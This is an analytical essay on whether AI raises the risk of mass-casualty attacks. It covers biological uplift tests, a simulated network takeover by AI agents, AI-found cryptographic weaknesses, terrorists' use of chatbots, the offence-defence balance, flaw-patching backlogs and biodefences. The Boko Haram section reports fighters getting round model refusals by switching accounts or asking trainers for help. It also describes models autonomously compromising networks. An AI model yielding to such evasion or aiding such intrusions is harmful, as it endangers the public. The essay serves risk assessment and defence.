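#### The developers' own judgements

AI companies know more about expert uplift than anyone else. Anthropic publishes some of this information in *system cards*, its reports on tests of new models. It uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, covers help with known weapons for people with only basic technical training. The higher one, CB-2, covers help with novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes.

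In its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. Both statements can be true, because a model could save a skilled team months of work without helping it create something worse than it could have made anyway. But these two kinds of help are hard to tell apart, and outsiders have to take much of Anthropic's reasoning on trust.

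Anthropic is also judging its own product. It has a reason to avoid declaring that a model has crossed a threshold, because it would then need stricter safeguards, but it may also benefit from describing its models as frighteningly powerful. Its assessments could therefore either understate or exaggerate the danger.

Anthropic at least gives up more by restricting access to its models than by making public statements. The Irish Times reports that its leading public model, Fable, hands most requests about biology and chemistry to an older model, Opus 4.8, which Anthropic considers safer for those subjects. In August 2026, the company announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 chosen targets, an important step in developing drugs. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic withholds this kind of research ability from general users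 of its most capable model. Designing a useful protein is a long way from designing a weapon, but it used to need a specialist.

#### A test nobody can run

To judge whether AI could help someone make a dangerous virus, researchers test separate skills, using harmless organisms or written questions, and then guess how those skills would combine. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biology at the think tank RAND, told The Irish Times that "you can't test biology end to end" because nobody should build the weapon. Jasper Götting, who helped write the virology test, says that even detecting a jump in ability would usually take slow and expensive laboratory work.

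Experts disagree a good deal about the level of risk. Guerra told Owens that most of the dangerous thresholds "have not yet been crossed", although AI's abilities are advancing very fast. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety expects a sudden and alarming jump in AI's biology abilities within a year, like the one Mythos brought in hacking. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, says there is no scientific consensus on the level of risk, but that society is unprepared regardless.

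RAND is also studying whether AI agents could enable less skilled people to use specialised biological tools. If they could, a novice would no longer need to know which tool to choose or what to ask it, and the gap between novices and experts would narrow. Agents have already done this to some extent in computer security.

### Taking over a simulated network

Testing whether an AI can break into a computer network is much easier, because researchers can build a network for the purpose. The UK's AI Security Institute built one that resembles a company's. To take it over completely, a model has to complete 32 steps, exploring the network and gaining access to one part after another. The Institute estimates that a human expert would need well over ten hours.

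The test differs from a quiz because errors accumulate. A model that has a 95 per cent chance of completing each step, and cannot recover from a failure, would finish all 32 steps less than one time in five. To do well, it has to notice its mistakes and try something else.

The Institute published results for several models in March and April 2026. It limited the number of *tokens*, or small pieces of text, that each model could read and write, which roughly capped how much work the model could do.

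| Model | Allowance (tokens) | Average steps completed, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 10 million | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 10 million | 9.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 100 million | about 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | 100 million | 22 |

Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, which it did in three of its ten attempts. Stronger models have appeared since.

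Opus 4.6 completed more steps with a larger allowance, which matters for novices because raising the allowance takes money but no skill. A beginner in a laboratory has to carry out the AI's advice by hand, but one with a hacking agent can leave nearly everything to it. The user's expertise therefore matters much less when the AI does the work itself.

#### The limits of the simulation

The simulated network had no staff or software defending it, and the test didn't penalise the models for setting off alarms. The Institute therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended organisation. The result is still worrying for the many real organisations that are badly defended.

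Ten attempts are also too few for a precise estimate. With three successes in ten, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 7 to 65 per cent. If the rate is 30 per cent and attempts are independent, the model has an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. In a simulation the model can start again each time, but a real company might notice the first failure and fix whatever had let the intruder in. The attacker could then try another company.

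The Hugging Face intrusion removed some of the doubt about real targets, since those agents broke into a working company. But killing many people through computers would take more than control of a company's network. Attackers would have to disable something like a hospital system or a power grid and keep it disabled while engineers tried to restore it. The Institute's results are strong evidence that AI has made intrusion easier, but much weaker evidence that individuals can now use it to cause a catastrophe.

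### Weaknesses in encryption

AI now produces mathematics that can't plausibly be described as only recombining what people already knew. Some of it concerns *cryptography*, the methods that keep messages, payments and software updates secure.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers by an internal version of Claude. One describes a new attack on lattice-based cryptography, a family of methods designed to withstand quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption now in use, though nobody has built one. An independent researcher who had reviewed the attack told NPR that it came as a surprise (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026). The attack concerns ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards that the US government wants everyone to adopt (Martin, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers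 say*, 2026).

The attack is useless in practice. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026), a panel of 21 outside researchers found that breaking today's encryption this way would take a number of quantum operations with at least 302 digits. The number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80 digits. But the panel thought it reasonable to expect improvements, and Anthropic said it had become somewhat less confident about these encryption methods in the long run. The other three papers were more reassuring and strengthened the case for a slower alternative. In July, Anthropic had reported that Mythos Preview had improved attacks on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption method, but neither result affected systems in use.

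#### The discovery the government did not describe

Two days after Anthropic's papers appeared, three US agencies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies were the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director. They added that recent advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography. According to CNA (2026), the White House repeated this assessment on 3 December after a meeting with six AI and chip companies.

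The NSA's warning probably did not refer to Anthropic's papers, or not only to them, though many people assumed it did. A US official said the warning concerned a different discovery but would not say which companies had made it, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report.

The NSA's advice also suggests that Anthropic's paper was not what alarmed the agency. It told the operators of sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new quantum-resistant standards, including the two that the paper attacks. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA also told operators to remove several older methods, some of which protect websites and cryptocurrencies, but did not say that anyone had broken them.

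Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed and called the matter "a big deal". Hindustan Times' *A quiet warning behind Big AI’s sudden rush to upgrade internet encryption* reports that when asked what was affected, he advised people to assume anything that uses RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, the two methods behind much of today's secure internet traffic. Cloudflare sells security services, which is a reason to treat his warning with some caution, but Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and others also supported the government's advice.

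The companies and the government therefore kept the discovery private and told people to replace the methods it might threaten. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the NSA wanted systems that nobody could repair immediately to be isolated and watched. The work is urgent partly because foreign spies store encrypted messages now in the hope of reading them later, and new encryption can't protect messages that somebody has already copied.

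#### Whether to go on looking

OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told his researchers to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems that might break cryptography, according to The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math*. But Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a computer scientist at MIT, told NPR that people with the best AI models should be encouraged to attack cryptography, because surviving such attacks is the only good reason to trust it.

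Vaikuntanathan is right about methods that people can replace before anyone exploits the weakness. Chen's instruction makes more sense for a discovery that an attacker could use immediately, since thieves or a careless employee could spread it before the repairs were finished. But nobody knows which kind of discovery it will be until after making it.

The evidence from cryptography about mass harm is less conclusive than the headlines suggested. Anthropic's attack, which outsiders have checked, is useless. The other discovery may be useful, but outsiders can't check it. People who trust the agencies will conclude that AI has found a real weakness in systems that billions of people rely on, but there is little other evidence for it.

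The evidence also doesn't transfer easily to biology. An AI can check a mathematical argument entirely on a computer, but it can't find out how a new virus behaves in a human body by reasoning alone. Discoveries in biology will therefore probably come more slowly and leave more traces, such as laboratories and orders for materials.

### Violent groups that already use AI

None of these tests shows whether violent people are using AI. Antonia Juelich, a terrorism researcher at the University of Cambridge, investigated this in 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist insurgency in north-east Nigeria. She published the results in 2026.

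HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* summarises what they told her. Both main factions used ordinary commercial models, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, to identify captured weapons, improve explosives, plan attacks and work out afterwards what had gone wrong. One man said they used to send 200 fighters and lose 60, and had learned with AI's help that 20 could sometimes be enough.

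The way the factions organised their use of AI is more striking than any single use. Between 2023 and 2025, foreign jihadists visited the camps to train selected commanders, on one occasion 30 to 50 people. Both factions set up special units to run the accounts. Ordinary fighters sent their questions to these units, which asked the AI and passed back the answers. When a model refused, trained members tried to get round the refusal, switched accounts or asked their trainers for help.

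#### How far to trust the interviews

Premium Times' *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs* reviewed the 93-page report and found no forensic evidence or company records to confirm the accounts. Juelich acknowledges that she couldn't corroborate several of them. Her witnesses were former members of the group, who may misremember or exaggerate. She doesn't claim to have measured how much AI improved the group's abilities, or that it enabled any attack that would otherwise have been impossible.

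Boko Haram was also very dangerous without AI. Its insurgency has killed more than 35,000 people in 17 years. A commander who loses fewer men may well credit the chatbot, when he might have learned the same lesson from his losses.

The study is better evidence about motives and organisation. If even half of these accounts are true, it is hard to maintain that terrorists are too conservative or too disorganised to bother with new technology, as sceptics sometimes argue. Some of the former members were also open to using weapons that cause mass casualties, though everything they described was conventional. Graig Klein, who studies terrorism at Leiden University, said in Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* that AI mostly improves abilities such groups already have and is less likely to give them new kinds of weapons.

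The study also shows a weakness in the laboratory trial as a model of terrorism. Hong and colleagues' participants worked alone after a single lesson. A group that picks its best people, trains them repeatedly and lets them specialise might get more out of the same AI, though it would still need a laboratory and someone able to work in one.

Lone attackers have used AI too, but it helped them less in the known cases. The German broadcaster DW describes a 16-year-old in Finland who stabbed classmates at his school in May 2025. He had written a manifesto with ChatGPT beforehand, which did not increase his ability to hurt people.

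### Results that would change people's minds

Repeating the laboratory trial with current models would provide the most useful new evidence on novices. If participants with AI completed the core tasks several times as often as those without it, it would be very hard to keep arguing that the need for hands-on skill protects us. If they again did no better, and the trial was large enough to detect a doubling of the completion rate, people who want restrictions because of the risk from novices would have to explain why better models had made no difference.

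If about 6.6 per cent of people succeed without AI, such a trial would need roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. That is more than four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. A longer trial might work as well with fewer people, because more of them would finish. A separate trial with trained biologists would be even more informative about the danger that Anthropic describes, and nobody would have to make anything harmful.

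Sceptics should worry if an AI repeatedly takes over computer networks while competent staff are trying to stop it, especially if the person who starts it has no training. People who expect catastrophe should be reassured if models that do well in undefended simulations keep failing against ordinary defences. Once people have replaced the affected systems, the government could publish the weakness the companies found. Cryptographers could then judge whether it was serious and whether they would soon have found it without AI.

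Real attacks would be the most direct evidence of how far AI has lowered the barrier. In October 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, including Juelich. The paper examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack, and ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major one may occur. Falsifiable predictions are useful in this debate because either side could otherwise claim almost any event as support.

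After an attack, investigators would have to find out what the AI contributed. A chat log full of questions about pathogens would prove intent, but the AI would have provided uplift only if it taught the attacker something he couldn't have found elsewhere, or helped him avoid a mistake that would have stopped him. Sceptics should change their minds if investigators found such a case, even if the attack failed.

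The absence of attacks is harder to interpret. If the chance of a catastrophic attack were 10 per cent a year, there would still be a 59 per cent chance of five years without one and a 35 per cent chance of ten. A sceptic can fairly count each year without an attack as evidence of a lower risk, but would need about 29 such years in a row to rule out a 10 per cent annual risk with 95 per cent confidence.

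## Whether defence can keep pace

Easier attacks are less dangerous if defence gets easier just as quickly. A technology's *offence-defence balance* is how much it helps attackers compared with defenders. The balance differs between computers and disease, and it can change as the technology improves.

### When both sides get better

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both increase their investment in the same proportion. They argue that in some important kinds of conflict, this helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

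A border wall shows how a defender can gain more than an attacker when both spend more. Half a wall is nearly useless because an invader can go around it, so finishing the wall gives the defender much more than twice the protection. France did not extend its Maginot Line along the Belgian border, apparently in part because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think France might have done notably better if both countries had spent twice as much.

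Software flaws follow a similar pattern. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender independently find each flaw with probability *x*. If the defender fixes every flaw it finds, the attacker can use only those it has found and the defender has missed, which average 100*x*(1 − *x*).

The formula assumes that everybody installs the fixes. People who never install them are exposed to all 100*x* flaws the attacker finds. The last column of the table assumes that these people make up 30 per cent of users.

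| Chance of finding each flaw (*x*) | Usable flaws, for people who install every fix | Usable flaws, for people who install none | Average over all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 10 | 9.3 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 50 | 32.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 90 | 33.3 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 99 | 30.4 |

As AI improves on both sides, people who install every fix become more exposed to attack at first, then less. Everyone else only becomes more exposed. The average number of exploitable flaws per user is hardly lower when each side finds 99 per cent of flaws than when each finds half. At 99 per cent, finding the last few flaws would help very little, but persuading half of the 30 per cent of users who don't install every fix to do so would cut the average from about 30 to 16.

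An attacker may need only one usable flaw, so an average of one is still risky. At *x* = 0.99, the chance that at least one flaw is usable is 63 per cent. For that chance to fall below 10 per cent, both sides would have to find about 99.9 per cent of the flaws.

The formula also shows how much a head start matters. If the defender's AI finds each flaw with probability 0.9 and the attacker's older AI with probability 0.3, the attacker has three usable flaws on average. Once the attacker catches up, the average rises to nine. If the attacker had the better AI and the defender had the older one, the average would be 63.

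#### Two assumptions that matter

Garfinkel and Dafoe assume in their model that nobody adds new flaws, although programmers change most software constantly. They think automated tools would decisively favour defence if defenders could find most of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appeared.

The model also assumes that the two sides find flaws independently. If both use similar AI, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender because it then fixes the flaws that the attacker would have used. There are signs of such overlap. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (2026), Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, complained in May that different researchers were using the same AI tools to report the same flaws. But overlap helps the defender only if it fixes flaws quickly, because an attacker's AI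 is likely to find them too while they remain unfixed.

The model's favourable result depends on defenders making the effort. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that an attacker who invests something will beat a defender who invests nothing, however good the available tools are.

### When publishing a discovery helps defenders

In 2019 OpenAI delayed the release of its language model GPT-2 because people might misuse it. Critics replied that publishing a weakness helps defenders fix it, an argument taken from computer security. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines whether this argument holds in other fields.

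They say the effect on attackers depends on whether they would have found the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. The people who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it. (An AI assistant would presumably widen this zone by helping less skilled people apply what they read.) The benefit to defenders depends on whether a remedy exists, whether anyone has the resources to develop it, and how hard it is to get people to adopt it.

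Software flaws favour defenders on all three counts. Programmers can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and computers can install it automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a weakness in physical locks that a researcher published in 2003. Publication showed burglars how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy for owners was to replace the whole lock system, which was expensive.

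Defence is even less likely to keep pace with nuclear weapons, because knowing how to design a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. If two hostile countries both learn how to make bombs, each becomes more able to destroy the other's cities without becoming much better at protecting its own, though fear of retaliation may deter them.

Shevlane and Dafoe expected many misuses of AI to exploit weaknesses that, like flaws in locks, are harder to fix than flaws in software. Criminals had already used an AI-generated voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's trust in familiar voices, a weakness that programmers can't fix.

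### Project Glasswing

Software should therefore be the easiest case for defence, and in 2026 Anthropic ran something close to a test of this. In April it announced that Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected defenders, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists the launch partners as Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access to the model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

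#### Finding flaws was the easy part

Mythos Preview found a flaw that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It found another in a line of code in video software that automated tools had tested five million times. In its first progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said on 22 May that about 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

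Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Many are maintained by a few volunteers, even when large companies depend on them. The June figures come from the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*, and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

| Open-source flaws | June 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws the AI found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
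| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed by the maintainers | 97 | 629 |

By November, maintainers had fixed only 12 per cent of the flaws that Anthropic had reported, and Anthropic had reported only 13 per cent of those its AI had found. They were fixing a little over 100 flaws a month. At that rate, the maintainers would need more than three years to deal with the reports they already had. The comparison is a little unfair, since many of the reports were recent and some will turn out to be mistaken.

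The speed of repairs was limited by how fast people could work. Outside security firms had to check that each flaw was real before reporting it, unless a project asked for unchecked reports. Maintainers then had to write and test a fix. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to report flaws more slowly. The team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, told Infosecurity Magazine that messages to its security inbox had risen from about nine a month to about 70.

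#### Doubts about the numbers

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck who has followed the project closely, thinks Anthropic has oversold it. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), he compared the severity ratings that Claude and the maintainers gave the same flaws. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, but the maintainers rated only 51.3 per cent that severely.

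Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) covers his November update. He found that 1,654 of the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's public ledger were duplicates, and that Anthropic had withdrawn 419 and marked only 217 as fixed. Anthropic's own total of 629 fixes is almost three times as high, and the company had not explained the difference when the article appeared. The article also quotes Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl. He had examined 34 of the 45 reports he received and found that 19 did not describe security flaws. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objects more broadly that Anthropic asks people to trust its results without releasing the details.

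These criticisms weaken Anthropic's claims about how dangerous the flaws were, but not the finding that repair is slower than discovery. False reports slow repair further because someone has to read them.

#### Companies that fix their own code

The open-source figures exclude partners' fixes to their own products, where the results look much better. Anthropic reported that business customers had used a publicly available Claude model to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mainly because they were repairing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), Microsoft had issued more than 5,100 security fixes by mid-November, compared with about 100 a month the year before.

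Microsoft's total doesn't show that its customers are safer, because nobody knows how many flaws remain. More encouragingly, of the roughly 95,000 flaws researchers catalogued worldwide in 2026, only about 200 were on the US government's list of those that attackers are known to have used. Defenders who can't fix everything can start with those. But the list includes only flaws that somebody has noticed being used, and the number attackers use could rise as AI makes flaws easier to exploit.

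#### From a fix to an installed fix

Attackers can also use a published fix to find the flaw it repairs. Anthropic's security team found that Mythos Preview could turn recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working attacks within hours, at about $2,000 each, according to the Atlantic Council. A Red Hat manager quoted in TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* (2026) estimated that the largest American companies take more than 40 days on average to install a critical fix. His employer sells help with this problem, but even if his estimate is several times too high, attackers have plenty of time to exploit a flaw before companies install the fix.

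A flaw that Anthropic found in Linux shows how the delay arises. It could let an attacker take over some servers without logging in. The Linux developers fixed it in mid-October. According to an earlier edition of Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), Ubuntu and Red Hat, which package Linux for their own users, were still working on their versions of the fix on 31 October, so even their careful customers couldn't install it yet. One researcher counted about 2.1 million servers that might be exposed, and somebody already seemed to be searching for them.

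#### Who was left out

The first partners were among the best-defended companies in the world, and most were American. Ee and Kraprayoon contrast them with hospitals, water companies and port authorities, which run essential services on old systems and struggle to hire security staff. These organisations used to be fairly safe because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets, but cheap AI hacking would remove that protection.

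In June, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare, according to the summary in Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing*. Anthropic also said there that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the fixes installed. Judging by the worked example, that is the right change. ARPA-H, a US government health research agency, is spending more than $40 million on tools that find and repair flaws in hospital systems, and is testing them on simulated hospitals first.

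IBM and Red Hat have announced a $5 billion project with 20,000 engineers to test and distribute fixes for open-source software. In July the US government launched Gold Eagle, a central office to receive reports of flaws and coordinate repairs. If these efforts speed up repairs, they may improve security more than a model that finds another 10,000 flaws.

### Defending people against disease

A software company can send a fix to a billion devices overnight, but there is no equally fast way to protect people from a new biological virus. Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. A better AI doesn't guarantee a better defence either. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that even a very capable model of proteins might fail to find a cure for a toxic agent that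 somebody designed with a weaker one.

Several defences exist all the same. The figures below are approximate, and many come from the Covid pandemic.

| Defence | Cost | Speed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | Free software exists; checking suspicious orders takes staff time | Before an attack | Companies with about 80% of the market, by the industry's own estimate |
| Monitoring wastewater | About $125 million a year for the US programme | Days or weeks after a disease starts to spread | About 40% of Americans, mostly for known diseases |
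| New vaccines | About $18 billion for the US Covid programme | 326 days from the virus's genetic sequence to Britain's first authorisation | Under 10% of people in low-income countries had a dose by the end of 2021 |
| Broad-acting antiviral drugs | Unknown | Immediate, if governments had stockpiled them | No approved drug works against most viruses |
| Masks and respirators | About $30 for a reusable respirator | Immediate, if people already have them | In early 2020 the US stockpile held about 1% of the masks a severe pandemic would require |
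| Cleaner indoor air | A few hundred dollars for a room filter | Works all the time once installed | Few ordinary buildings |

#### Screening DNA orders

Most laboratories buy custom DNA from specialised companies. Many of these companies check each order against a list of dangerous sequences and ask questions if they find a match. This screening is one of the few defences that can stop a biological attack before it begins, and it works whether or not the attacker used AI.

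AI could undermine the screening of DNA orders by redesigning a dangerous protein so that it still works but no longer resembles anything on the list of known threats. In a study published in *Science*, a team led from Microsoft (Wittmann et al., 2025) used AI to design more than 70,000 variants of 72 dangerous proteins, entirely on computers, and ran them through four screening programs, which missed many of them. The researchers kept the problem quiet while they worked with the programs' makers to fix it, as they would have with a software flaw. Afterwards, the programs caught about 97 per cent of the variants most likely to work.

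The study is encouraging because defenders found the weakness first and could fix it. But nobody made the proteins, so the researchers had to predict which ones would work. The 3 per cent that screening still misses also matters more than it would in a spam filter, although an attacker whose order is flagged risks an investigation.

Good screening software doesn't help if companies don't use it properly. In a test published in 2024, researchers at MIT ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 shipped them. A terrorist might lack the institutional backing the researchers had, but the result suggests that the 80 per cent coverage figure overstates the protection. As of 2025, no US law required every DNA company to screen its orders, which gives careless companies a cost advantage.

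#### Noticing an outbreak early

Early detection is valuable because epidemics grow exponentially. If infections double every three days, a system that detects an outbreak at 10,000 infections instead of a million gives people about 20 more days to respond.

Wastewater can reveal a disease before many people have seen a doctor. But most programmes look for known pathogens, so they could miss a new one. Laboratories can instead read all the genetic material in a sample and look for anything unusual that is becoming more common. This costs more, and the signal from a new virus may be very faint at first.

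#### Vaccines and drugs

Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence. Testing and manufacturing took nearly all of the following year. AI that speeds up design would therefore save little time unless trials and factories also became faster. Governments and drug companies aim to produce a vaccine within 100 days.

Even a quickly developed vaccine might be too slow on its own. An outbreak of 10,000 infections that kept doubling every three days would in theory reach eight billion people in 59 days. Real outbreaks slow down as people stay at home or become immune, but the calculation shows why a vaccine should be combined with measures that work sooner. If those measures lengthened the doubling time to 12 days, the same growth would take about 235 days.

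Some viruses are also hard to vaccinate against. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of HIV, which has no vaccine after decades of research. A drug that worked against many viruses would be especially useful because governments could stockpile it before knowing what the next threat was.

#### Masks and clean air

Masks and air filters have the same advantage, since they stop airborne particles whatever those particles contain. At $30 each, reusable respirators for 50 million essential workers would cost $1.5 billion, less than a tenth of the cost of the US vaccine programme. Those workers could then keep the water supply and hospitals running while everyone else stayed at home.

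Clean air can protect people without their having to do anything. Some researchers hope to go beyond filters with far-ultraviolet lamps, which kill germs in the air and appear to be much safer for people than ordinary germicidal lamps. In one experiment, the lamps removed about 98 per cent of airborne bacteria from a room-sized chamber within five minutes. They need more testing in ordinary buildings, partly because they produce some ozone. Neither filters nor lamps would stop a disease that spread mainly by touch, food or insects.

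The think tank RAND has proposed nine measures against AI-assisted biological weapons, including public-health preparedness. Owens says RAND treats preparedness as a form of deterrence. A person who wants to kill millions has less reason to attempt a biological attack if it will probably cause only a small outbreak.

### How the two fields differ

In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) argue that Mythos was relatively easy to deal with, because a few weeks' head start might have been all that software defenders needed. Vaccines, stockpiles and disease monitoring take far longer. Judging by the November figures, they seem to have been too optimistic about software. A few weeks was enough for Mozilla, but many volunteer projects needed more than seven months. Their main point still holds, because a hospital with competent staff can install a fix in an afternoon, and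 a vaccine factory takes much longer to build.

Costs favour software defenders too. OpenAI produced 948 working attacks on Linux in an October test for about $1,300 each, according to Hackaday. Attacks are cheap, but one fix can protect every copy of a program at almost no extra cost per user. Vaccine doses, by contrast, have to be made and delivered for each person. At $10 a dose, vaccinating eight billion people once would cost $80 billion, and a different pathogen might require another vaccine. Nobody has a reliable estimate of what an AI-assisted biological attack would cost, but it would surely be a tiny fraction of $80 billion.

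Vaccination can protect even people who refuse it, an advantage over software fixes that is easy to miss when comparing the two. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If 70 per cent of people have a vaccine that completely blocks transmission, each case infects only 0.9 others on average and the outbreak dies out, so the 30 per cent who refused the vaccine are mostly safe too. In the software example, the 30 per cent who never install fixes stay exposed to every flaw the attacker finds, because the attacker can target them directly.

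Partial measures can combine to stop an outbreak. If each case would otherwise cause three infections, masks that cut transmission by 40 per cent and cleaner air that halves it would together reduce that number to 0.9. Disease defences can therefore tolerate many individual failures as long as each case causes fewer than one new infection on average. Above that threshold, one missed case can start an epidemic. If each person would normally infect ten others, vaccinating 70 per cent still leaves three infections per case, and the outbreak keeps growing.

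A single failure of defence is usually less serious in computer security. A criminal who breaks into one hospital's systems can do terrible harm there without endangering every other hospital. The exceptions are self-spreading programs and flaws in components that nearly everyone uses, which can endanger millions of systems at once.

### Threats with no good defence

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of defence failing to keep pace. A pathogen that evaded both vaccines and the immune system, as some scientists fear mirror bacteria would, might be almost as hard to defend against. Filters and respirators could still protect people, but not farms and forests. Defence is also harder when a disease spreads unnoticed. HIV spread for years before doctors recognised it because infected people stayed healthy for so long, and monitoring that relies on patients falling ill would miss a similar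 disease today.

In computing, flaws are hardest to fix in equipment that people can't easily update. Ee and Kraprayoon note that flaws in chips are rare, but that the affected chips may stay in service for decades. Cheap drones pose a similar problem. Shevlane and Dafoe thought that power stations and oil facilities had no cheap and effective protection against them, because a drone can approach from any direction.

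As with Nielsen's dominant recipes for ruin, the case for restricting access is strongest where defenders have nothing adequate to build.

### Measuring who is ahead

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) warns that the balance can mean several things, such as how much damage attacks do or how difficult they are. The paper suggests that asking which side is ahead is less useful than finding ways to help defence. That is sensible advice for an engineer, but a government deciding how long to restrict a model still needs to know whether defenders are catching up.

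Counts of flaws found don't answer that question, because they rise when either side gets better tools. These measurements would be more informative:

- How long it takes until 90 per cent of users have installed a critical fix, compared with how long it takes attackers to start using the flaw. Defenders are gaining if the first number falls faster than the second.
- The share of serious flaws that volunteer projects fix within 90 days of a report.
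- How often attackers succeed against hospitals and water companies, and how long services take to recover.
- The share of DNA companies that refuse dangerous test orders when inspectors place them without warning.
- How many infections occur in a simulated outbreak before the monitoring system raises an alarm.
- The share of essential workers who already have a respirator that fits.

Most of these data cost little to collect compared with the defences themselves. The biological data matter most, because few deliberate biological attacks have taken place and a country with untested defences has no other way to discover that they don't work. Attacks on computers are already common, but victims often don't disclose them. If the law required hospitals and utilities to report break-ins promptly, the reports would show fairly soon whether AI was helping their defenders.

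## How access controls work and how long they hold

Access controls can give hospitals and vaccine makers time to build defences, for as long as the controls hold. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 review by the research organisation GovAI, divides developers' controls into five practices. Developers can filter a model's training data, or train the model further to behave safely. Once people are using the model, developers can monitor them and limit who gets access. The fifth practice, testing before release, helps developers decide which safeguards a model needs but blocks nothing by itself. Developers and governments can also protect model weights from theft and restrict the sale of chips.

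### Removing dangerous material from training data

A language model learns biology from its training text, so its developer can try to prevent it from learning the dangerous parts by removing them from that text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. They searched every document for words associated with dangerous biology. In one version, a small AI classifier then sorted some of the documents with two or more such words into those to keep and those to remove. A stricter version removed every document the search had flagged, about 8 per cent of the total. Filtering with the classifier took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training.

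The filtered models did badly on questions about risky virology but matched the ordinary model on unrelated subjects. When O'Brien and colleagues trained them on some 300 million tokens of the kind of material the filter had removed, the models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with earlier safeguards. Those safeguards try to suppress knowledge already in a finished model. A little further training can bring that knowledge back, whereas a filtered model has to learn the subject from the beginning.

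A filtered model can still use information it is given. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well. They point out that a person who can find the passage with a search engine gains little from the AI. That is less reassuring if the passage is easy to find but hard to understand, since language models are good at explaining difficult text. Adding a second safeguard fixed this weakness, but no set of safeguards they tried withstood every combined attack.

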